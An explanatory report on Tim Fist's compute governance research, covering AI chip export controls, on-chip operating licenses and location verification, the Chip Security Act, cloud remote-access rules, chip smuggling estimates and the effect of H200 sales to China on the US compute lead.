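# Tim Fist's research on compute governance: chip controls, export enforcement and data center policy

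## Why computing power can be governed, and what Fist has worked on

Tim Fist is a policy researcher at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, DC. He studies compute governance, the use of computing power as a lever for AI policy. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and researchers count it in arithmetic operations. Fist has written, mostly with co-authors, about security features inside chips, US limits on selling chips to China, and how to get large data centers built in the United States. All of this work is based on the premise that a government can see, measure and withhold computing hardware much more easily than it can data or algorithms.

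### Chips, clusters and export controls

An AI chip is a specialized data center processor, such as NVIDIA's H100 or H200. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Topic Overview*, 2026). A cluster is a group of connected AI chips, sometimes spread across several data centers, that can work on one task. Companies use clusters for training, which builds a model from enormous quantities of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users.

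US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces them. In the fall of 2022 the Biden administration used export controls to try to cut Chinese buyers off from advanced AI chips, with fixed performance thresholds determining which chips were restricted. The ban covers any chip whose maker used US technology, software or equipment, even if the chip was made abroad, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, explained in *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023).

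### From engineering to policy

Fist came to policy from engineering. He spent four years as a machine learning engineer, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Tim Fist*, and was head of product at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy. He then led strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. By 2023 he was a fellow at CNAS. *Tim F*, a speaker page from the chip industry trade association SEMI, lists his subject that year as governing AI through computing hardware. He is a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, where he studies AI chip security, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's profile *Tim Fist*.

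His two best-known CNAS papers came out within four months of each other, and Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist* lists most of what followed:

- October 2023 (CNAS): a paper on chip smuggling, with Erich Grunewald.
- January 2024 (CNAS): a report on controls built into chips, with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers.
- June 2024 to February 2025 (IFP): *Compute in America*, a series on building AI data centers in the United States.
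- April 2025 (IFP): a report on the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed to fit under the US thresholds, and a week later testimony to a House committee on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.
- October and December 2025 (IFP): two assessments of whether to sell China NVIDIA chips more powerful than the H20.
- March 2026 (IFP): a paper on the US program to promote AI exports, and another on whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for US customers.

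After moving to IFP, Fist started with data centers and returned to his work on chip exports within a year. *Timothy Fist*, a later profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists his interests as compute policy and "differential technological development", which means advancing safety and defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He was still at IFP in August 2026, when he and his colleague there, Saif Khan, considered in *Should we pace AI self improvement* whether governments should be ready to slow the automation of AI research.

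### Why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The standard statement of the premise comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024). Its nineteen authors include Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and several OpenAI employees, but not Fist.

They argue that compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialized chips in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. A regulator can therefore get an idea of who has the means to train a large model.

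Computing power is excludable because a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it. A government that controls chip sales can therefore deny compute to a particular buyer. A chip's capacity is also finite, so whatever one company is using is unavailable to others. Data and algorithms are different, because anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it freely. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

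Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure each one's operations per second, memory, and speed of data exchange with other chips. Rules can therefore set exact thresholds for when they apply, as the 2022 export controls do.

All this helps much more because only a few companies make AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer can't appear quickly. A government that wants to monitor chip sales, block them or apply a threshold therefore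 needs to reach only a handful of firms. Sastry and colleagues concede that this could change.

They also rated compute, data, algorithms and human talent as high, medium or low on each of these four properties. Compute was rated high on all four, and was the only input rated high on any. Algorithms were rated low for both detectability and excludability. Data is just as hard to detect but a little easier to withhold, and talent is the hardest of the four to measure.

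These marks are judgments, and the high ones apply to compute in bulk. But the contrast with algorithms is hard to dispute, and Fist relies on it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call compute "America's asymmetric advantage" because policy can durably shape who gets large amounts of it, but not who gets algorithms or training data. Some recommendations in the Institute for Progress report depend on particular properties of compute. The proposal that intelligence agencies use satellite imagery and infrared sensors to look for foreign data centers assumes that compute is detectable. The proposed registry of AI chips works only if chips can be counted and few companies sell them.

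### Finding a data center, and knowing what it does

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues use an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s as an example. Eight of these chips in a standard server draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. A building for such a machine can cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and a power connection. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

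Only large clusters of chips are this visible. A single chip fits in a suitcase, which is why smuggling is a problem. Even a large cluster can be hard to detect. Its owner can put the data center underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

Learning about the models inside a building is harder, because satellite images show nothing about them. A regulator needs reports from the operator, which raise privacy concerns. Some signals are fairly unobtrusive, though. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data that its owner stores on site. An operator could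 therefore tell the two apart without looking at anyone's data.

Frontier training runs are becoming easier to observe as their power demand grows. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, cites an Electric Power Research Institute projection that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, at least 150 times the draw of the Amazon machine.

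### Keeping a buyer out

Excludability has a weak point because most users rent time on chips from cloud providers over the internet. An export control can keep a chip out of a country without stopping customers there from using it remotely. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand, through a cloud service. Fist and colleagues called Kimi K3 the best Chinese model of August 2026, and they describe this kind of access as legal.

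A provider that rents out a chip still controls it and can cut a customer off. Access can therefore still be restricted, but the government has to regulate the rental service as well as the shipment of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access, in the same month that new licensing reopened a path for H200 sales to China.

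The Institute for Progress report puts the US advantage over China at 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power, but only about 10 times in access to it. Licensed sales, smuggling, foreign chip factories and cloud rental account for the difference. If US companies' access is roughly in line with US production, the two ratios imply that Chinese companies get something like 80 to 90% of their computing power from chips that China did not make. Efforts to deny China computing power have therefore been very incomplete so far, but most of what it uses still passes through somebody whom the United States or an ally could regulate.

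A trained model, unlike a chip, is only a file. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals the file, or downloads it when a developer publishes it, gets the result of a huge training run without owning the cluster. Chip controls can't get a stolen file back. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this would add about seven months to the US lead. They argue that chip controls also help limit distillation, since a small model can learn less from a large one.

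### What an operation count tells a regulator

Quantifiability covers two measurements. One is hardware capacity, meaning the number of chips and their speed. The other is the number of operations used to train a particular model, which regulators use as a proxy for the model's capability. Hardware measurements stay accurate whatever happens in AI research, but the proxy goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

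Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, the 20,000-chip Amazon machine would need about 145 days for 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, about 560 chips could reach the same capability in the same time, and they would draw about 0.7 megawatts instead of 25. The efficiency gain therefore weakens detectability and excludability as well as the threshold, because a buyer who needs 560 chips is far easier to miss than one who needs 20,000.

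Regulators already have this problem with compute thresholds. Heim and colleagues give 10²⁶ training operations as an example of a regulatory threshold, and warn that such numbers can become outdated fairly quickly. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that began at 10²⁶ would have missed these models, some of which advanced the frontier. Specialized models can require far less computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

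Some critics take this as a reason to abandon hardware controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because enforcement is leaky. It also argues that AI has developed beyond what a policy centered on hardware can address.

Heim and colleagues reply by distinguishing absolute from relative capability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability for everyone, including the companies with the most compute. After two years of sixfold annual gains, 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from the few organizations with the largest clusters, and a government can still govern those organizations through their hardware. Kaplan's account partly supports this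 reply. He credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A rough calculation converts a compute advantage into a lead in time. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as its rival, and the rival's effective compute (hardware times algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of *g* each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the rival's hardware grows at that rate and its algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, *g* is about 20, and a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about nine months. Fist and colleagues think that efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or more. At tenfold, the lead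 falls to about eight months.

Their estimate of the actual US lead over China is also eight months. The match is probably partly luck, since the calculation leaves out distillation and assumes that the rival gets new algorithms immediately. Still, the calculation suggests why a very large compute advantage produces a fairly modest lead. The lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, so going from 10 times to 100 times the compute would only double the lead, to between 16 and 18 months.

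The argument about relative capability also has a limit, because a model that can help somebody design a pathogen remains dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere. Fist and colleagues accept this, and they expect new high-risk capabilities to spread widely eventually, whatever happens to chip exports. They want a longer US lead mainly to allow time to build defenses against cyber and biological attacks, and to negotiate with China from a stronger position.

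## Rules enforced by the chips themselves and by cloud providers

An ordinary export control applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. After that, the US government can do little about where the owner sends the chip or how they use it. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed addressing this with "on-chip governance", secure mechanisms in a chip or its associated hardware that can verify or limit how someone uses the chip.

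They criticize existing controls for being broad as well as for being vulnerable to smuggling. To work at all, the controls have to cover many countries and customers, which reduces US chip firms' sales and gives other countries a reason to build supply chains without American parts. If a chip could enforce conditions after the sale, the government could allow more sales and restrict only particular users or uses.

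### The security module and the operating license

The core of the design is a security module, a hardened component that every high-performance data center AI chip would contain. It works roughly like this:

1. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, is genuine and up to date. Chips usually do this with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each release with a secret key, and the module holds a matching public key that can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
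2. Where the terms of the export require it, the module also checks for an operating license. This is a digital key, specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.
3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

When someone finds a security flaw and the manufacturer releases a patch, the firmware check requires owners to install it to keep their chips running. The government could also use software updates to change the conditions on chips it has already allowed to be exported.

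Operating licenses let officials stop a smuggled chip without finding it. They only have to learn that it is missing, and its license then expires without renewal. Aarne, Fist and Withers would also withhold renewal from an owner who refuses a legally required check. With a 90-day license, a smuggled chip could run for up to three months, but an honest customer would also have up to three months to sort out a failed renewal. A one-week license would shorten both periods.

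NVIDIA has publicly rejected back doors and kill switches in its chips, arguing that attackers can exploit a deliberate weakness as well as governments can. Aarne, Fist and Withers had already written that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. That seems right about back doors, since the buyer would know about an operating license and accept it when buying the chip. But the license would still be a kill switch, because someone other than the owner could stop the chip.

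Requiring chips to have renewable licenses also creates new targets for attackers. Someone who stole the keys for signing licenses might be able to keep smuggled chips running, and someone who broke into the renewal service might be able to stop thousands of legitimate ones. Foreign buyers would have to trust the US government not to delay renewals during a trade dispute. The proposal limits these risks somewhat by focusing on data center chips and excluding most consumer graphics cards.

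### Proving a claim without revealing the data

The security module only determines whether a chip runs. The design relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show what the chip has been doing. A TEE is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter.

Suppose a developer has to show that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Approved software inside the TEE counts the operations. The chip then uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement that gives the count and identifies the software that produced it. This process, called remote attestation, lets the regulator check the signature and trust the count without seeing the model, the code or the training data.

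Attestation might also show which dataset a developer used, though that is harder. This would help enforce rules like the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large models trained on biological sequence data. Aarne, Fist and Withers also think attestation could support international agreements, since governments could agree to more if they had a trustworthy way to check on each other.

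How private this is depends on what the rules require. A TEE can attest to a single total, but it could also attest to much more about a customer's work, and a regulator might be tempted to ask for that. Attestation also covers only participating chips, so a developer could report honestly on 10,000 chips while using another 5,000 for unreported work. The paper therefore also calls for a way to track who owns data center chips, and for some physical inspections.

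Much of the technology is already in use. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Aarne, Fist and Withers found many of the features they needed in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. But these products mostly protect a cooperative owner from outsiders. In export enforcement, the attacker may be the owner. Commercial designers don't typically plan for an attacker who has physical access to the chip and perhaps a well-funded laboratory.

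### How much protection is enough

The amount of hardening a chip needs depends on who has it. The CNAS report considers three settings:

- **Minimally adversarial.** Users have little reason to attack the mechanism. A US company that reports its own training runs might be an example, and something close to today's commercial security could be enough.
- **Covertly adversarial.** Users would cheat if they could do it without getting caught. The chip doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as an attack leaves traces that an inspector will find.
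- **Openly adversarial.** Users don't care about getting caught. A buyer of smuggled chips in China will never let an American inspector in, so the hardware itself has to hold out.

The authors propose starting with an easy case, exports that the government already plans to allow to places with a high risk of diversion. As an extra precaution for these exports, manufacturers could soon ship firmware with an early version of the operating license. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, which is permanently marked by any interference and works where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move toward tamper-proof hardware, reducing the need for visits.

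They estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with between 18 months and 4 years of serious technical work, most of it on physical security. That period starts when the firms commit to the work, so the estimate doesn't give a date. It applies to new chips, because nobody can add a hardened module to chips that customers already own, although a firmware update can reach them. This is a good reason to build the hardware before anyone needs it, and they point out that governments could leave the mechanisms switched off until then.

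I'd-rather-not-pay is the obvious response from a chip company, and the proposal offers export access in return.

Under "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise a firm better access to foreign markets if the firm built specified security features. Commerce might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to stop presuming that it will deny licenses for lower-risk customers in China. The idea comes from vaccine policy, where governments have guaranteed a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The commitments would cost the Treasury nothing, because firms would earn their return from sales that the controls now prevent.

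A firm would have to believe the promise will last for years, and recent US policy makes that difficult. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration said four months later that it wouldn't enforce the system. Another risk is that if Commerce relaxes controls and somebody then defeats the security features, the chips will already be abroad. Aarne, Fist and Withers would reduce this risk by first testing the features, through official attempts to break them and public prizes for finding flaws, and by opening riskier markets only as the features prove secure.

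### Location verification

By 2025 Fist was recommending a much simpler measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) proposed that chip designers add location verification, a technical check that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in a forbidden place. Smugglers can fool human inspectors fairly easily, and they can combine many small orders into a large cluster once the chips are in China. An automated check could be run repeatedly on every chip.

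The method uses a message's travel time. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, which stops the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip between a server and a chip means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because someone trying to cheat could use a radio link, which can be faster than fiber. If the server is in Singapore, even 1,500 km rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km away.

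An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can't seem nearer than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is outside China, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. Some places are much harder to check than Singapore. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on the Taiwanese shore there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the opposite coast, and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

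A good reply leaves several things open:

- It applies to one moment. The owner could ship the chip to China the next day, which is why checks have to recur.
- It doesn't identify the user. A customer in Beijing could be renting the chip over the internet.
- Strictly speaking, it locates the secret key. An owner who managed to extract the key could answer from another machine near the server, so location verification still needs some resistance to tampering.

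A smuggler may also not reply to a verification request. Grunewald and Fist would treat this as useful information, since the designer would know which chips had not responded and who bought them. Designers would ask buyers to verify new chips within a month of shipping, and would investigate and tell BIS when a notable batch went missing. This helps to catch the exporter, but the missing chips keep working unless they also need an operating license.

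The location check seems to reduce privacy only slightly. The chip's owner chooses when to run it, and the designer learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it is computing. Designers could add the feature through a firmware update, though they would also have to install the landmark servers.

Whether industry could do this soon is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and he is a cosponsor of the bill in question. In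 December 2025, NVIDIA announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The basic check is therefore probably feasible when chip owners cooperate, but Foster's account doesn't establish whether it would be reliable when they don't.

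### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would turn some of this into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text and compares them with the original. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the changes are easy to see:

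| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Exporters must report failed checks and signs of tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

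The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. It need not resemble the design that Aarne, Fist and Withers described. Commerce could choose location signals, company attestations or periodic audits at the customer's site. If it chose audits, the law could take effect without any chip getting a new feature. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. That criticism seems fair, but Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules.

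The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) describes his approval as the last one the measures needed and says the final text of the defense package was due within days. In early December the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law.

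If the president signs the March text in December 2026, the basic requirement would not have to apply until December 2027, and any requirement for stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and each chip would be checked before it could connect. This plan is very similar to the operating license of 2024.

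### Cloud providers as checkpoints

The government can also regulate the use of rented chips through cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks help enforce money-laundering law. Providers would secure their customers' models against theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Much of this needs no new hardware. A provider can probably use billing records and basic data on how its machines run to tell training from inference and estimate the number of operations. But it can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments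 (TEEs) will eventually make these checks possible. They also want AI companies that run their own data centers to have the same duties, and they warn that customers could move to countries with laxer rules.

The US government adopted a narrower version of this idea in November 2026. According to BIS (2026), its new rule on remote access should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers already serving such customers above the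 threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. An arrangement like the one in Thailand that the White House described for Kimi K3 would now need a license if it were large enough.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far below the size of today's largest clusters. A Chinese company could still rent about 560 H100s without triggering the rule, and in two years' time that many might match the 20,000-chip Amazon machine.

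BIS counts all the chips in data centers that operate as a linked whole, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several of its own connected sites. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from unrelated providers, none of which would see the total. That would be awkward for one large training run but much less so for inference, because each site can serve users separately. The rule also depends on what the exporter or provider knows, and a shell company can conceal a Chinese parent. The record-keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed would help with both problems, as long as someone combines the records from different providers and checks who really owns the customers.

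## Chip smuggling and legal sales to China

The remote-access rule restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It doesn't help BIS find chips already moved to China, a problem Fist had worked on since 2023. That year, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, he and Erich Grunewald pointed out that BIS had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be. They proposed a chip registry and a program of random inspections.

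### Inspecting a random sample

Exporters would report each controlled chip they sold abroad, and owners would report any they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks BIS would pick some chips at random and give their owners a short deadline to present them for inspection. In the cheapest version, the owner would mail the chip to a US Commercial Service office, where staff would check its ID and look for signs of tampering. Fist and Grunewald assumed that nobody could get a chip back from China within the deadline without attracting attention.

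BIS wouldn't have to inspect many chips to notice a big loss. If *N* chips are missing out of a stock of *S*, each random check has a chance *N*/*S* of landing on a missing one. The chance that *n* checks all land on chips that are where they should be is (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. For BIS to have a confidence *p* of finding at least one missing chip, this has to equal 1 − *p*, so the number of checks is:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

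Fist and Grunewald estimated that there were about 1 million exported controlled chips in 2023. To be 90% confident of noticing that 10,000 were missing, BIS would need ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) checks, which is 229. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year. The same 229 checks are much less useful against smaller losses:

| Chips missing out of 1 million | Chance that 229 checks find one | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
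|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 229 |
| 1,000 | 20% | about 2,300 |
| 100 | 2% | about 23,000 |

The inspections were ideally meant to keep smuggling down to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI lab needs. A smuggler who took 1,000 chips would probably get through any one round of inspections, but later rounds could still detect the chips if they stayed missing. After two years and 916 checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip would be about 60%.

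The formula assumes that the registry is honest and complete, that BIS chooses chips at random, and that checking a missing chip always exposes it. If owners could fool inspectors half the time, the chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 chips with 229 checks would fall from 90% to 68%. Fist and Grunewald also suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while that part of the market stays small, which smugglers could exploit by splitting their orders.

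They put the cost at about $11 million a year, or around 5% of BIS's budget at the time. Almost all of this pays for staff in 30 field offices and a small central team. An inspection itself costs only about $200, so going from 500 inspections a year to 5,000 would add less than $1 million. Data centers would lose the use of about one chip in 2,000 each year, far fewer than they already replace because of hardware failures.

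A failed inspection wouldn't recover the chip, but BIS could investigate the owner, visit its other sites or temporarily stop it from buying more chips. In a 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist proposed both location verification and a requirement that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner.

### How many chips smugglers move

In 2023 their best guess was that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. They thought a determined effort could move thousands to tens of thousands a year. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Some of the increase probably reflects better evidence, since in 2023 they had little beyond reports of small underground markets.

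The 2024 estimate comes from simulating two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions about the number of front companies and the size of their orders:

- **Shell companies** buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China.
- **Real cloud providers** in third countries, which smugglers set up as fronts, buy large numbers directly from chip companies or server builders. They keep some chips and send the rest to China.

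An inspector who visits this kind of cloud provider will find a working data center full of chips. The registry would let the inspector ask for a particular chip by its ID, which is a much better test.

Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and another handled an order worth $103 million. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Resellers described using overseas shell companies and labeling shipments as tea or toys. The first order cost $50,000 per chip. If the price per chip was about the same in the other two cases, the three would total roughly 12,000 chips, which is close to the bottom of the estimated range, so the median estimate depends mostly on smuggling that nobody has documented case by case.

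Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This seems to support the median estimate, but sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

A range this wide shows the limits of the claim that compute is detectable. A cluster of 140,000 H100s would draw about 180 megawatts before cooling and be hard to miss, but the same chips spread among many buyers would blend in with the other servers in ordinary data centers. Even if officials find a large cluster, they can't tell from that how its owner got the chips. The range is also a good argument for the registry, which might help most by replacing these guesses with a measurement.

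### What H200 sales would do to the US lead

By Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, smuggled chips made up only about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024. The other sources they counted were Huawei's chips and legal H20 imports. A decision to sell China better chips could therefore matter more than smuggling, and most of Fist's later work on exports is about such decisions.

*The H20 Problem*, which Fist published with the Institute for Progress in April 2025, proposed closing gaps in the export rules to keep 1.3 million AI chips from going to China. In October, Fist and three co-authors estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) that selling the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of NVIDIA's flagship at about half the price, could shrink the US advantage in new compute from 31 times to less than 4 times. Fist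 said that allowing sales of any meaningful quantity would be "functionally ending the export control regime", according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*.

President Trump decided against selling Blackwells, NVIDIA's newest generation at the time, and attention moved to the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. Fist and three co-authors analyzed that chip in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. It is slower than a Blackwell, but a buyer can make up the difference by connecting more H200s. They estimate that a Chinese lab could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money.

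Without any exports or smuggling, they put the US advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times. The assumptions in the two papers allow a rough reconstruction, which measures chips in "B300-equivalents", after NVIDIA's flagship Blackwell:

1. US chip companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. Customers in the United States get 75% of these, or 5.17 million.
2. Chinese companies produce 167,000. The ratio is 31, the figure in the B30A analysis.
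3. That ratio gives Blackwells credit for doing arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate. Hopper and Huawei chips need at least 8 bits. If everyone uses 8 bits, Chinese production is worth 1.5 times as much relative to a B300, about 250,000 in all, and the US advantage falls to 21.
4. If US companies can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, about 70% of their new compute runs three times as fast. This multiplies the US total by 2.4 and raises the advantage to about 49.

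Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, according to the paper's summary. (The detailed results put the low end at 1.3.)

The high figure comes from a fairly cautious scenario in which China spends enough to have bought 26% of NVIDIA's planned output, which was China's share of NVIDIA's revenue before the 2022 controls. That money would buy 1.13 million B300-equivalents of Blackwells, but H200s offer only 70% as much training performance per dollar, so China gets about 0.79 million. With another 0.25 million from Chinese factories and 0.28 million in smuggled Blackwells, the US advantage is about 3.9 with 8-bit arithmetic and 6.6 with 4-bit, compared with published figures of 4.0 and 6.7.

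The low figures depend on much stronger assumptions. They assume that every US chip company sells to China, including Google and Amazon, which generally rent out their chips instead of selling them. They also assume that production can't expand, so each chip China buys leaves fewer for everyone else.

Comparing these figures with 21 to 49 exaggerates the effect of legal sales, because the sales scenarios include smuggling and the 21 to 49 range doesn't. With the same 0.28 million smuggled Blackwells and no legal sales, the US advantage would be only about 10 to 12. Sales in the cautious scenario would roughly halve that, which is still a big change. The smuggling figure is extrapolated from the 2024 median estimate of 140,000 chips, about 4% of that year's US production. If the true number was 10,000, the share was 0.3%, and the advantage without legal sales would be much closer to the published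 21 to 49.

### The case for selling

The main argument for selling is that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually compete with NVIDIA outside China. Khan and colleagues reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet even Chinese demand. They expected Chinese output to reach only 1 to 2% of US production in 2026, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing much of Huawei's. They also think Beijing will protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, since Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20.

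A harder objection for Khan and colleagues is that China's best AI developers have more reason to fix Huawei's unreliable software if they can't buy American chips. They accept that this could happen, but note that Beijing was already pushing the AI company DeepSeek to work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. They also argue that better software would be of little use unless Huawei could make many more chips.

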